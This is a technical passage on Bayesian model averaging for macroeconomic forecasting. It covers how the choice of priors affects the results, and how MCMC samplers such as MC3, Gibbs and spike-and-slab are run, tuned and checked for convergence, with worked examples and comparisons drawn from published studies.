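In 1999, Edward George proposed a remedy called dilution priors, which lower the probability of models that closely resemble one another. One type multiplies a model's prior probability by the determinant of its predictors' correlation matrix, which is 1 for uncorrelated predictors but about 0.1 for two predictors with a correlation of 0.95. This penalizes models that contain two nearly identical predictors. But it doesn't penalize models with only one predictor, so a dataset with 28 employment series still has 28 one-predictor models that use employment.

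Another type of prior assigns probability to groups or theories first and then divides it among the models within each. In the example of the three almost identical price indexes, equal prior probability for all eight models gave a posterior probability of 0.98 that at least one index belongs. The forecaster could instead give the empty model a prior probability of one half and divide the other half equally among the remaining seven models. The group's prior probability is then one half rather than 7/8, and its posterior probability falls to 0.89. Each index's own inclusion probability stays low, at about 0.33.

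Dilution priors may matter more for interpretation than for forecasting. Steel reports that Moser and Hofmarcher compared a uniform prior with a dilution prior on African growth data and found similar predictive accuracy but large differences in inclusion probabilities.

The other remedy is to convert the series to factors. The 28 employment series then largely collapse into a few factors. But this brings back the question of the model prior, because a large panel also produces many tiny factors. In Koop and Potter's data, the hundredth factor captured about a ten-millionth as much of the panel's variation as the first. They tried three model priors:

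- θ = ½ for every factor
- θ = ½ for the largest factors, which together hold 99.9 percent of the panel's variation, and zero for the rest
- θ proportional to the variation each factor captures, starting from 1 for the largest factor.

The table gives the posterior expected number of factors.

| Model prior | GDP, c = T | GDP, c = K² | Inflation, c = T | Inflation, c = K² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all factors | 90.5 | 4.1 | 38.3 | 5.9 |
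| Equal for the largest factors | 3.7 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| Proportional to variation | 2.2 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 2.9 |

The value of c has little effect when the model prior rules out the tiny factors. Otherwise, it determines whether the regression has four factors or ninety, and Koop and Potter's forecasts from the ninety-factor version were very poor.

### How far do the answers move?

The most detailed evidence on how much the choice of prior affects the results comes from studies of economic growth across countries, which, like macroeconomic forecasting, are short of observations. Ley and Steel tried eight combinations of priors on data for 72 countries with 41 candidate predictors.

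| c | Model prior | Expected number of predictors | Models holding half the probability | Probability of top model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | θ = 7/41 | 9.2 | 1,461 | 0.9% |
| T | θ = ½ | 19.8 | 9,348 | 0.2% |
| T | Beta-binomial, m = 7 | 10.8 | 3,569 | 0.7% |
| T | Beta-binomial, m = 20.5 | 12.9 | 5,489 | 0.5% |
| K² | θ = 7/41 | 6.3 | 40 | 6.2% |
| K² | θ = ½ | 9.9 | 1,598 | 1.2% |
| K² | Beta-binomial, m = 7 | 5.7 | 27 | 5.6% |
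| K² | Beta-binomial, m = 20.5 | 6.0 | 36 | 5.2% |

The priors changed which predictors looked important as well as how many. With c = T, raising θ from 7/41 to ½ increased the inclusion probability of labour force size from 0.04 to 0.95 and lowered that of the number of years an economy had been open from 0.56 to 0.07.

Two rows of the table, c = T with θ = 7/K and c = K² with θ = ½, agree closely. In these data, both combinations multiply a model's odds by about 0.024 for each extra predictor, so their results were almost bound to agree. One influential study of growth had in effect used the first combination, and another had used the second. Ley and Steel call the match a fluke, but people had taken it as a sign of robustness.

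The table also shows how a large c concentrates the posterior. With the beta-binomial prior and m = 7, moving from c = T to c = K² cut the number of models that hold half the probability from 3,569 to 27. On another growth dataset, with 67 candidates, the same change raised the top model's probability from 6 to 66 percent. Feldkircher and Zeugner (2009), in *Benchmark Priors Revisited*, call this concentration on a tiny set of models the supermodel effect. They object that the usual fixed values of c produce it, and propose a hyper-g prior that lets the shrinkage adapt to the quality of the data. When the data are noisy, the effective c falls and the probability spreads over more models.

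The instability matters in practice when statistical agencies revise their figures. Ciccone and Jarociński found that the estimated importance of possible growth determinants varied enormously across revisions of international income data. Feldkircher and Zeugner (2012) replied that much of this instability came from how the averaging was set up.

Concentration does not necessarily harm prediction, though. Ley and Steel repeatedly held out 15 percent of the countries and predicted their growth. On the data with 67 candidates, c = K² with the beta-binomial prior and m = 7 had an average log score of −1.75, slightly better than −1.78 with c = T. On their other two datasets, c = T was slightly better. Only c = T with θ = ½ clearly failed. Under that combination, the empty model beat averaging in 51 of 100 trials on the 67-candidate data, compared with 10 to 16 under the other seven combinations.

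Porwal and Raftery (2023), in *Effect of Model Space Priors on Statistical Inference with Model Uncertainty*, crossed eight model priors with three coefficient priors on 14 datasets that had 14 to 3,116 candidate predictors. The best combination overall was the coefficient prior with c = √T and a beta-binomial model prior that makes every model size equally probable. Replacing that model prior with a fixed inclusion probability of θ = ½ made point prediction about 18 percent worse on their measure. Fixing θ so that seven predictors were expected matched the beta-binomial prior on point prediction but did worse at estimating coefficients.

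"Complexity" priors, which multiply a model's prior probability by 1/K or 1/K² for each predictor it includes, had the worst overall scores. The 1/K version gives the first predictor the same odds as the winning beta-binomial prior does, but its penalty for each additional predictor stays the same however many prove useful, which probably explains much of the gap in scores.

The case against θ = ½ is therefore fairly strong, but the best c is still disputed. In earlier work, Porwal and Raftery found that both c = T and c = K² did worse than a hyper-g prior, local empirical Bayes and c = √T. A 2011 comparison by Eicher, Papageorgiou and Raftery favoured c = T with θ = ½ over a fixed θ with seven expected predictors, though it relied on simulations and one growth dataset. None of these studies tested forecasts of a macroeconomic series through time. Random splits of a dataset are an easier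 test because the held-out observations follow the same relationships as the rest.

*Bayesian Model Averaging and some applications* (Steel, 2022) recommends hyperpriors on both c and θ, a combination studied in *Mixtures of g-priors for Bayesian Model Averaging with Economic Applications* (Ley and Steel, 2012). The free BMS software, described in *Bayesian Model Averaging Employing Fixed and Flexible Priors* (Zeugner and Feldkircher, 2015), offers both, so the combination is easy to try. Hyperpriors have their own parameters, so a forecaster should still rerun the analysis with a few different settings and report how much the forecasts change.

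## How does a Markov chain explore more models than can be listed?

With 100 candidate predictors, a forecaster cannot compute the sum over all models that Bayes' rule requires. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) avoids the sum by moving randomly from model to model, with each step depending only on the current model. Each step compares just two models, and the sum cancels from the ratio of their posterior probabilities. In the long run, the chain visits each model in proportion to its posterior probability.

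### Adding, dropping and swapping predictors

The standard version for regressions is Markov chain Monte Carlo model composition, or MC3, which David Madigan and Jeremy York published in 1995. Their chain adds or drops one predictor at a time. Jacobson and Karlsson also let the chain swap a predictor in the model for one outside it. Eklund (2006), in *Essays on Forecasting and Bayesian Model Averaging*, tests a version with all three moves, which works as follows:

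1. Start from any model.
2. With probability one half, pick one of the K candidates at random, and propose dropping it if it is in the model or adding it if it is not. Otherwise, pick one predictor in the model and one outside it, and propose swapping them.
3. Multiply the proposed model's prior probability by its marginal likelihood, and divide by the same product for the current model.
4. If this ratio is 1 or more, move to the proposed model. If it is below 1, move with a probability equal to the ratio, and otherwise stay.
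5. Record the current model, even if it has not changed, and return to step 2.

In the earlier example with predictors A and B, the four models had equal prior probabilities, so only their Bayes factors against the empty model matter. These were 17.3 for A, 10.1 for B and 5.2 for both. From the model with A alone, the chain has three possible moves:

| Proposed move | Ratio | Probability of accepting |
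|---|---|---|
| Add B | 5.2 / 17.3 | 0.30 |
| Swap A for B | 10.1 / 17.3 | 0.58 |
| Drop A | 1 / 17.3 | 0.06 |

The chain proposes the swap half of the time and each of the other moves a quarter of the time, so it leaves A on about 38 percent of steps. It stays at A on the other 62 percent, and each stay counts as another visit. Unlike a search that accepts only improvements, the chain sometimes moves to a less probable model, so it can leave a model that is more probable than its neighbours but not the most probable overall.

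The same ratio includes the model prior. If each predictor had an inclusion probability of 0.1 instead of one half, adding B would multiply the model's prior probability by 1/9, and the probability of accepting the addition would fall from 0.30 to 0.03.

The ratio in step 3 is complete only because each proposal is as likely as its reverse. Suppose a programmer instead chose between "add" and "drop" with equal probability, then picked a predictor of the right kind. From a model with five of 100 candidates, the chance of proposing a particular addition would be 1/2 × 1/95, but the chance of proposing its reversal would be 1/2 × 1/6. The general Metropolis–Hastings rule corrects for this. Writing q(M′ | M) for the probability of proposing model M′ from model M, the acceptance probability is

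α(M → M′) = min{1, [p(M′) p(data | M′) q(M | M′)] / [p(M) p(data | M) q(M′ | M)]}

In this case the correction multiplies the ratio by 95/6, or about 16. Without it, the chain would favour small models for no statistical reason.

### Why the visits match the posterior probabilities

If 1,000 separate chains are spread over the four models in proportion to their posterior probabilities, 516 are at A, 300 at B, 154 at the model with both and 30 at the empty model. On the next step, about 129 of the chains at A propose adding B, and about 39 of them move. About 39 of the chains at the larger model propose dropping B, and all of them move because A alone is more probable, so the two flows cancel. Swaps also cancel, with about 150 chains moving from A to B and 150 from B to A. The number of chains at each model therefore stays the same on average, although individual chains keep moving.

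This property is called detailed balance:

p(M | data) × q(M′ | M) × α(M → M′) = p(M′ | data) × q(M | M′) × α(M′ → M)

To check detailed balance when proposals are equally likely in both directions, suppose M′ is the less probable model. The chain accepts a move from M to M′ with probability p(M′ | data)/p(M | data), so the left side becomes p(M′ | data) × q(M′ | M). The chain always accepts the reverse move, so the right side is p(M′ | data) × q(M | M′). The two sides are equal because q(M′ | M) = q(M | M′).

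Once the chain reaches the posterior distribution, detailed balance keeps it there. To approach that distribution from any starting point, the chain must also be able to reach every model and must not move through them in a fixed cycle. Adding and dropping predictors can turn any subset into any other, and the steps on which the chain stays at the same model prevent a fixed cycle. Swaps alone would not be enough, because they never change the number of predictors.

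These long-run claims are easy to check in a small problem. Van den Bergh, Clyde and colleagues (2026), in *Reversible Jump MCMC With No Regrets*, used data on 442 diabetes patients with ten candidate predictors, which give only 1,024 models. Their two samplers, which also drew the regression coefficients, matched every exact inclusion probability to within 0.001.

### What happens when the coefficients stay in the chain

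MC3 needs a formula for the marginal likelihood. Without one, the chain has to sample the coefficients as well as the list of predictors, and the usual acceptance rule no longer works when the number of coefficients changes. That rule uses a ratio of probability densities, and the ratio of a density over five dimensions to a density over six has no direct meaning.

Peter Green's reversible jump MCMC, published in 1995, moves between models with different numbers of coefficients by drawing extra random numbers to make the dimensions match. For example, to add a predictor to a model with five coefficients, the sampler draws a number u and combines it with the current coefficients to produce six new ones. The acceptance ratio contains each model's likelihood, coefficient prior and model prior, the probabilities of the proposals, the density from which the sampler drew u, and a Jacobian, which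 accounts for any stretching when the sampler converts the old numbers into the new ones.

With the g-prior, nearly all of this disappears. Suppose the sampler draws all the proposed model's coefficients from their exact posterior distribution under that model. Bayes' rule, rearranged, gives

likelihood × coefficient prior ÷ coefficient posterior = marginal likelihood

The reversible jump ratio contains the left side for the proposed model and its inverse for the current one. The coefficients therefore cancel and the Jacobian is 1, which leaves the Metropolis–Hastings rule given above. As Eklund points out, the sampler then doesn't need to draw the coefficients at all.

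When the coefficients remain in the chain, as in most models with stochastic volatility, the sampler can reject a useful predictor merely because it proposed a poor coefficient for it. Van den Bergh and colleagues note that reversible jump has a reputation for being hard to program. Their alternative keeps all K coefficients in the chain and holds the excluded ones at exactly zero, so the number of dimensions never changes. On the diabetes data, its simpler steps were less informative but much quicker, and for the same computing time it did better for some predictors and worse for others.

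### Gibbs sampling

A Gibbs sampler goes through the predictors one at a time and randomly includes or excludes each, given which others are currently in the model. If r is the ratio of the posterior probability of the model with the predictor to that of the model without it, the sampler includes the predictor with probability r/(1 + r). Starting from the model with A alone, it adds B with probability 5.2/(5.2 + 17.3), or 0.23.

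MC3 would accept the same addition with probability 0.30. If it later proposed dropping B from the larger model, it would do so with probability 1, compared with 0.77 for Gibbs. For any single predictor, min(1, r) is greater than r/(1 + r), so MC3 is always more likely to change the model. A theorem that Peter Peskun proved in 1973 implies that MC3 gives more precise estimates from the same number of steps, provided both samplers pick the predictor at random. In practice, most Gibbs samplers go through all K predictors in order and count the whole pass as one iteration, so iteration counts from the two methods are not comparable. The names also vary between papers, with Koop and Potter using "MC3" for the one-at-a-time conditional draws that Eklund calls Gibbs sampling.

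Both samplers waste computation in a large panel. If a model contains five of 100 candidates, 95 percent of single-predictor proposals are additions, and the chain rejects most of them after computing a marginal likelihood. Robert Kohn, Michael Smith and David Chan proposed in 2001 that the sampler first draw the predictor's status from its prior. If the prior inclusion probability is low, the draw usually leaves the predictor out, and the sampler doesn't need to compute a marginal likelihood. In their application, this method needed about a tenth as many likelihood evaluations as Gibbs sampling, although each step was less informative.

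### A narrow spike instead of an exact zero

Stochastic search variable selection, which Edward George and Robert McCulloch introduced in 1993, is the approach mentioned earlier that keeps every predictor in the regression. Statisticians call its tight prior for "excluded" predictors the spike and its loose prior for included ones the slab. The sampler alternates between drawing all K coefficients given the current priors and assigning each predictor to the spike or the slab, based on how likely its coefficient is under each.

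Suppose the spike has a standard deviation of 0.01, the slab has a standard deviation of 1, and inclusion has a prior probability of one half. The two densities are equal at a coefficient of about 0.03. The predictor's inclusion probability is 0.07 if its current coefficient is 0.02 and 0.97 if the coefficient is 0.04.

The method needs no marginal likelihoods, but it can get stuck. Suppose a predictor is uncorrelated with the others and has a least squares coefficient of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.1, so it clearly belongs in the model. If the sampler currently has it in the spike, the tight prior pulls its coefficient down to about 0.005, and only about one draw in 180 lands beyond 0.03. MC3 would add the same predictor almost as soon as it proposed it. Widening the spike helps the sampler move, but makes it harder to tell a small effect from none. Van den Bergh and colleagues add that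 if the two variances stay fixed as the sample grows, the method may never settle on the true model. The method also has to draw all K coefficients on every iteration, even when few of them matter.

### Drawing every indicator at once

Because their factors were uncorrelated, Koop and Potter could use a faster sampler, which the statistician Merlise Clyde described in 1999. When predictors are uncorrelated, the variation that one explains does not depend on which others are in the model. If the error variance σ² is also known, the odds of including factor j are

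[θ/(1 − θ)] × (1 + c)^(−1/2) × exp{[c/(1 + c)] × SSⱼ/(2σ²)}

where SSⱼ is the sum of squares that the factor explains. The ratio SSⱼ/σ² is the square of a t-statistic. With c = 100 and θ = ½, a factor with a t-statistic of 1 has an inclusion probability of 0.14, one with a t-statistic of 2 has 0.42, and one with 3 has 0.90.

None of these odds depends on the other factors, so the sampler can draw all K inclusion choices at once, like tossing K differently weighted coins. It then draws a new error variance given the chosen factors, and repeats. Only the error variance links one model to the next, so successive models can differ in dozens of factors. MC3 would need at least dozens of steps to make the same change.

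This shortcut does not work when predictors are correlated. If housing permits and housing starts overlap, the evidence for one depends on whether the other is in the model, so independent coin flips cannot decide which to include. A forecaster who wants inclusion probabilities for recognisable series has to return to a slower sampler.

### Getting a forecast from the run

Suppose that, after the burn-in is discarded, a very short run on the four-model example visits A, A, B, B, A, the model with both, A, A, B and A. The averaged forecast is the mean of the forecasts from these ten visits, 2.33 percent, compared with the exact 2.30. The estimated inclusion probability of A is the share of visits to models that contain it, 0.7 compared with the exact 0.67. For B it is 0.4 compared with 0.45. To get the forecast variance, Koop and Potter average each visited model's expected squared outcome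 over the ten visits and subtract the square of the averaged forecast.

When the marginal likelihood has a closed form, the forecaster can use the run only to find which models to include. The three visited models have exact Bayes factors of 17.3, 10.1 and 5.2, and dividing each by their total gives renormalised probabilities of 0.53, 0.31 and 0.16. The forecast from these weights is 2.30 percent, even though the run never visited the empty model.

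The top model should also be chosen using these exact products, because visit counts are unreliable in a large model space. In Koop and Potter's GDP regressions with c = T and equal prior probabilities, the best model they found had a marginal likelihood about 5 × 10^14 times that of a typical model in the average. But there were roughly 10^49 possible models. The less probable ones were so numerous that together they held nearly all the probability, and a search like this may miss models better than the best one it finds.

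### What each step costs

Each new proposal requires one regression. The program can compute the cross-products of all the predictors and the outcome once, before the chain starts, and then pick out the rows and columns for each proposed model, so the work per proposal doesn't depend on the number of observations. By Eklund's operation counts, a regression with ten predictors and 400 observations takes roughly 600 arithmetic operations this way, compared with nearly 100,000 for a standard method that starts from the data.

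Eklund timed several methods on a mid-2000s desktop computer, with 100 candidates, 400 observations and models of about 20 predictors. At the measured speeds, a million steps would take 50 minutes with a general-purpose regression routine but less than four minutes with one that updates the previous solution. Generating proposals and keeping count of the visited models takes over 90 percent of the time in the faster version, so speeding up the regressions further would save little time.

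Rounding errors can also build up with repeated updating. The sweep operator, one of the methods, adds or removes a predictor by changing the stored matrix in place, and its results gradually drifted from the correct answer. It did about as well as the others for roughly the first 7,000 steps, and Eklund suggests restoring the original matrix at regular intervals.

MC3 is now available in standard software, including Stata, so most forecasters will never program these calculations, but they still have to judge whether the chain has explored the models widely enough.

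### Why correlated predictors slow the chain down

Suppose a panel of 100 series contains two almost identical measures of industrial production, and the chain is at a model that contains the first. Replacing it with the second would give an equally probable model, but a chain that only adds or drops series one at a time has to pass through a model with both or neither. Dropping the first measure would lose its whole contribution to the fit, so the chain usually has to add the second one first. Adding it does not improve the fit, and with c = 100 and equal model priors the chain accepts the addition only one time in ten. The chain also proposes the second measure only once in 100 steps, and after adding it, drops it again half of the time instead of dropping the first. On average the replacement takes about 2,000 steps.

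With c = K², or 10,000, the chain accepts the useless addition only one time in 100, and the same change takes about 20,000 steps. So the prior that concentrates probability on fewer models also makes it harder for the chain to move between them.

A swap makes the change in one step. From a model with seven predictors, one in 651 proposed swaps exchanges the right pair, and the chain almost always accepts it.

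Swaps don't help as much when two or more predictors have to change together. For example, GDP growth might depend only on total employment, while the panel contains employment in goods and services, and employment of men and women, but not the total. Either pair adds up to the total, so the two models fit equally well, say with an R² of 0.40. Swapping services for women leaves goods and women, which don't add up to the total. If that lowers R² to 0.25 in a sample of 100, the chain accepts the swap about once in 50,000 attempts. A better route is to add women, swap goods for men and then drop services. But the chain has to propose these changes in a suitable order among thousands of others, and after the first one it will probably drop women again.

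The two pairs are separate groups of good models with poor models between them, and a macroeconomic panel can contain many such groups. Eklund measured the effect in simulations with 15 candidate predictors, few enough to compute all 32,768 posterior probabilities exactly. Most predictors were independent in the easy design. The hard design had three pairs with correlations of about 0.998 and two further groups that were close to exact linear combinations. The table shows averages over 100 simulated datasets. "Coverage" is the share of the total posterior probability held by the models the chain has visited.

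| Sampler | Steps to 90% coverage, easy design | Steps to 90% coverage, hard design | Seconds to 99% coverage, hard design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add and drop | 3,237 | 19,601 | 0.72 |
| Add, drop and swap | 2,950 | 10,561 | 0.62 |
| Gibbs | 3,023 | 18,689 | 0.69 |
| Kohn, Smith and Chan | 5,452 | 33,985 | 0.67 |
| Swendsen–Wang | 3,208 | 3,588 | 0.69 |

Correlation made the add-and-drop chain about six times slower, and swaps recovered roughly half of the loss. The Swendsen–Wang sampler, which David Nott and Peter Green adapted from a physics method, was hardly affected. It links strongly dependent predictors into random clusters and proposes reversing the status of a whole cluster at once, dropping its included predictors and adding its excluded ones. Its results are good evidence that the slowdown comes from changing only one or two predictors at a time. But its steps take longer to compute,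 and by the time coverage reached 99 percent, it no longer had an advantage in computing time.

Every sampler in the hard design took more than half a second to reach 99 percent coverage, while computing all 32,768 models exactly took about 0.2 seconds. With so few candidates, a forecaster is better off listing the models than running a chain. With 100 candidates, it is impossible to list every model or measure coverage exactly, so a chain stuck in one group of models can look stable.

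Getting stuck distorts inclusion probabilities more than forecasts. A chain that never leaves models with the goods and services series will give the series for men and women inclusion probabilities near zero, and a second run from another starting point may reverse the result. The averaged forecast will hardly change, because both pairs imply the same total. It gets worse only when the groups of models forecast differently, for example when two series that had always moved together diverge just before the forecast origin.

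## How many iterations and how much burn-in are enough?

A finite chain gives inexact probabilities for two reasons. Its early steps depend on the starting model, and its later steps are a random sample that misses some models and visits others too often or too rarely. Discarding the early steps as burn-in reduces the error from the starting model, but the sampling error shrinks only if the chain runs longer or mixes faster.

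In published studies, researchers have run from a few thousand to five million iterations and discarded between 1 and 50 percent of them as burn-in.

### How large is the sampling error?

If every step were an independent draw from the posterior, the standard error of an estimated inclusion probability p after N kept steps would be √(p(1 − p)/N), as in an opinion poll of N people. But each model differs from the previous one by a predictor or two at most, so a step carries much less information than an independent draw. The standard error is then

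√(p(1 − p)τ/N)

where τ is the autocorrelation time, the number of steps worth one independent draw. To calculate it, the forecaster records a 1 whenever the predictor is in the model and a 0 whenever it is not. If ρⱼ is the correlation between values j steps apart,

τ = 1 + 2(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + ρ₃ + …)

The table uses p = 0.1 and an illustrative τ of 500.

| Kept steps | Equivalent independent draws | Standard error |
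|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20 | 0.067 |
| 100,000 | 200 | 0.021 |
| 1 million | 2,000 | 0.007 |
| 5 million | 10,000 | 0.003 |

After 10,000 steps, an inclusion probability of 0.1 could easily be estimated as 0.03 or 0.17. Halving the error takes four times as many steps.

Predictors in the same run can have very different values of τ. In the earlier example of two almost identical measures of industrial production, a chain that only added or dropped series took about 2,000 steps to replace one measure with the other. The τ for each measure is therefore roughly 2,000, and after 10,000 steps an inclusion probability near one half has a standard error of 0.22. With c = K², the replacement took about 20,000 steps, so even after five million steps the standard error is 0.03. A forecaster should therefore calculate τ for several predictors, including some with close substitutes.

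With a Gibbs sampler, inclusion probabilities can be estimated more precisely with little extra computation. Hadj-Amar and Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian Variable Selection with the Quasi-Posterior*, average the probabilities with which the sampler includes a predictor, instead of the ones and zeros that record whether it did. In the four-model example, a Gibbs sampler at the model with A alone adds B with probability 0.23. Recording 0.23 removes the noise from that random draw, but not the noise from slow movement among the other predictors.

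### How much does burn-in matter?

Suppose the chain starts at a model that contains a predictor whose true inclusion probability is 0.1. The estimate at the first step is then too high by 0.9. If τ is 500 and the autocorrelation decays at a steady rate, this error shrinks by almost two thirds every 250 steps. With no burn-in, the average over 10,000 steps would be too high by about 0.02, a third of its standard error. Discarding the first 1,000 steps cuts that bias to less than 0.001. Discarding 5,000 makes the estimate worse, because the bias was already negligible and the smaller sample raises the standard error from 0.067 to 0.095.

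In simulations with 15 candidate predictors, Eklund could compare her chains with the exact posterior probabilities. She divided each chain into five consecutive batches, discarding nothing before the first. She then compared each batch with the exact answer using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. When the predictors were highly correlated, visit frequencies from the sampler that adds, drops and swaps predictors failed the test in 21 percent of first batches and 17 percent of later ones, so the starting model explains only a small part of the failures.

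This reasoning holds only if the chain moves freely once it has left its starting model. But a chain can start in one group of good models and take a million steps to reach a better group. A burn-in of 50,000 steps would then remove almost none of the bias, and nothing in the early part of the run would show that the burn-in was too short.

### Visit frequencies or exact probabilities?

When the marginal likelihood has a closed form, the forecaster can weight models by visit frequency or by renormalised probability. Renormalised probabilities depend on which models the chain visited, not how often, so an unusual run of visits to one model does not affect them. Burn-in also matters less, because a poor model visited near the start gets a tiny weight and a good model found during burn-in is worth keeping.

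The advantage can be large when a modest number of models account for most of the probability. The table shows the number, averaged over the five batches, of Eklund's 100 datasets that failed the test for the same sampler and design.

| Steps per batch | Failures, visit frequencies | Failures, renormalised probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 38 | 0.8 |
| 50,000 | 23 | 0.8 |
| 100,000 | 14 | 0.2 |
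| 200,000 | 10 | 0.4 |
| 400,000 | 5 | 0.4 |

Eklund concludes that 15,000 steps were enough for renormalised probabilities, while visit frequencies needed about 400,000. In the design with mostly independent predictors, 15,000 steps were enough for both. The starting model had a small effect on the renormalised results, since 12 of their 13 failures were among the 500 first batches.

With 100 or more candidates, renormalising can give very inaccurate inclusion probabilities because it assigns every unvisited model a weight of zero. Suppose that 100 leading models each have a posterior probability of 0.005 and that none of them contains housing permits. The other half of the probability is spread evenly over a million models that all contain permits, so the true inclusion probability of permits is 0.5. In 100,000 independent draws, about half land on the million low-probability models, so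 the visit frequency of permits is very close to 0.5. But those draws include only about 49,000 different low-probability models, which together hold 2.4 percent of the total probability, while the 100 leading models are all visited and hold 50 percent. Renormalising therefore gives permits an inclusion probability of 2.4/52.4, or less than 0.05.

Clyde and Ghosh (2012), in *Finite population estimators in stochastic search variable selection*, prove that renormalising over the sampled models generally causes bias, which may be the largest part of the mean squared error. García-Donato and Martínez-Beneito (2011), in *Inferences in Bayesian variable selection problems with large model spaces*, also favour visit frequencies, having compared chains that sample from the posterior with methods that search for good models and then renormalise. Steel explains that searching and renormalising may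 look more efficient, but how the search picks models can bias the results. He adds that much of the most widely used software renormalises anyway.

Clyde and Ghosh propose a correction from survey sampling, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which divides each sampled value by its probability of entering the sample. In the housing permits example, the sampler had about a 5 percent chance of visiting each small model. Dividing each visited model's weight by 0.05 makes it count for 20 similar models, and the estimated inclusion probability returns to about one half. In practice the forecaster must estimate these chances. Clyde and Ghosh report a lower mean squared error than with either standard method, with little extra computation.

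The better estimate therefore depends on how concentrated the posterior is, which the prior strongly influences, as the growth studies showed. A forecaster who uses a loose coefficient prior and expects few predictors can usually renormalise safely. With θ = ½ and a hundred factors, as in one of Koop and Potter's versions, renormalising would ignore nearly all the probability.

### What have researchers done in practice?

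Jacobson and Karlsson, with about 80 candidate predictors of Swedish inflation, first ran trial chains of 500,000 steps from several starting models. They then used five million steps, visiting between 60,000 and 90,000 different models out of roughly 10^24 possible ones, an average of 55 to 85 steps per visited model.

Eklund and Karlsson also ran five million steps, with a burn-in of 50,000, for each of three panels with 77, 146 and 161 series. They list the same settings for averaging over subsets of 20 factors. There are only about a million such subsets, so evaluating each one once would have been quicker and left no sampling error.

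Other runs have been much shorter. Petropoulos, Siakoulis and colleagues (2023), in *Macroeconomic forecasting and sovereign risk assessment using deep learning techniques*, compared Bayesian model averaging with neural networks on nine US series. They used the BMS software with 20,000 draws and a burn-in of 10,000. The candidate predictors were lags of 12 series. If τ were 500, 20,000 draws would be equivalent to 40 independent ones. Fewer candidates usually mean a smaller τ, but this is still a short run for drawing conclusions from individual inclusion probabilities.

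Groen, Paap and Ravazzolo, in *Online Appendix for "Real-Time Inflation Forecasting in a Changing World"*, explain unusually fully how they chose their settings. They forecast US inflation with 19 candidate predictors, in regressions whose coefficients and error variance can jump at unknown dates. They ran 24,000 draws and kept every second one after the burn-in, which left 10,000. The appendix gives the burn-in as both 2,000 and 4,000 draws, but only 4,000 fits the number kept. The chain mixed more slowly for a version in which the coefficients and variance change every quarter, and they raised the total to 44,000 draws.

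Hadj-Amar and Jewson's simulations are a recent example from statistics. They ran 3,000 iterations, discarded the first 1,500 and used about 20 candidate predictors.

For some of these samplers, one iteration is a whole pass through the predictors, so the last column of the table converts the iteration counts to approximate numbers of proposed changes.

| Study | Iterations | Burn-in | Predictors reconsidered per iteration | Proposed changes |
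|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eklund and Karlsson | 5,000,000 | 50,000 | one, or a swap of two | 5,000,000 |
| Groen and colleagues | 24,000 | 4,000 | all 19 | 456,000 |
| Hadj-Amar and Jewson | 3,000 | 1,500 | all, about 20 | 60,000 |
| Petropoulos and colleagues | 20,000 | 10,000 | one | 20,000 |

So the run with the fewest iterations considered about three times as many changes as the run with 20,000.

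### What can convergence checks miss?

Running several chains starting from different models is the most useful check. It also gives a standard error without calculating τ. If four chains estimate an inclusion probability as 0.08, 0.10, 0.11 and 0.13, the standard deviation between them is 0.021, and the standard error of their average is half that, about 0.010. If the differences are much larger than expected from τ, some chains are probably stuck.

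Agreement among chains is weaker evidence of convergence than disagreement is of non-convergence, because all the chains can miss the same good models. If a chain from a random starting model has a 10 percent chance of reaching an isolated group of good models, four chains would all miss the group about two thirds of the time. Starting models can also be more alike than they look. If a forecaster draws them by tossing a fair coin for each of 100 predictors, nearly all will contain between 40 and 60 predictors, and the chains may drop the useless ones in similar ways. Better choices include the empty model, a large model, and a model that leaves out the leading predictors from an earlier run.

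Other checks use a single chain. Hadj-Amar and Jewson plot each predictor's running inclusion probability and check that it settles. But after 100,000 steps, one more step can move a running average by at most 0.00001, so the line flattens even when the chain is stuck. Groen and colleagues used John Geweke's test, which compares the average over the first 20 percent of the kept draws with the average over the last 40 percent. This test can detect a chain that is still drifting away from its starting point, but not one that spends the whole run in the wrong group. In their four sets of results, it rejected equality of the two averages for at most 6 percent of the inclusion indicators, about what chance would produce at the 5 percent level.

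Groen and colleagues also calculated the inefficiency factor, τ, which was typically about 29 for the inclusion indicators. They wanted the variance of each estimated mean to be at most 1 percent of the posterior variance. This takes 100 × τ draws, or fewer than 4,000 here even for the indicator with the largest τ. That standard is fairly loose, since it allows a standard error of 0.05 for an inclusion probability of one half. Their 10,000 draws reduce that standard error to about 0.027. Their appendix omits the 2 before the correlations in the formula for τ, although their verbal definition requires it. If their program also omitted it, the typical τ would be about 57 and the standard error about 0.04.

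Three of the predictors, the real price of oil and two other commodity prices, could not be checked in the five-quarter regressions because the chain almost never selected them. If the chain never selects a predictor, its indicator never varies and has no autocorrelation to measure. The predictor may be useless, or useful only alongside others that the chain never tried with it.

With a closed-form marginal likelihood, the forecaster can also compare visit frequencies with exact probabilities. Steel reports that Fernández, Ley and Steel suggested using the correlation between the two as a sign of convergence. A low correlation often means that the run is too short. But the calculation covers only visited models. A chain stuck in one group of models can visit them in the right proportions, so the correlation may be close to 1 even if an unvisited group holds half the probability. A few leading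 models can also dominate the correlation and hide large errors in the rest.

### Estimating how much probability the chain has missed

The statisticians Edward George and Robert McCulloch proposed a method in 1997 that estimates how much of the total posterior probability the visited models hold. It resembles the way biologists count fish by tagging some and seeing how many tagged fish turn up in a second catch. Eklund and Karlsson describe it for forecasting with large panels. The calculation uses two separate chains, each starting from a random model:

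1. Run a short chain and list the different models it visits. Add up their exact products of prior probability and marginal likelihood, and call the total G.
2. Run the long chain and find f, the share of its steps spent at models on that list.
3. Since f estimates the list's share of all the probability, estimate the total for the whole model space as G/f.
4. Add up the exact products for the different models that the long chain visited, and divide by G/f.

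Suppose G is 30 in arbitrary units and the long chain spends 25 percent of its steps at the listed models. The estimated total is then 30/0.25 = 120. If the values for all the models the long chain visited add up to 108, those models hold about 90 percent of the posterior probability.

In the Swedish inflation study, Jacobson and Karlsson estimated that the visited models accounted for 92 percent of the posterior probability. This estimate limits the error from renormalising. If the visited models give a predictor an inclusion probability of 0.10, its true inclusion probability is 0.92 × 0.10 plus 0.08 times its unknown inclusion probability among the unvisited models. If the 92 percent is right, the true value lies between 0.09 and 0.17.

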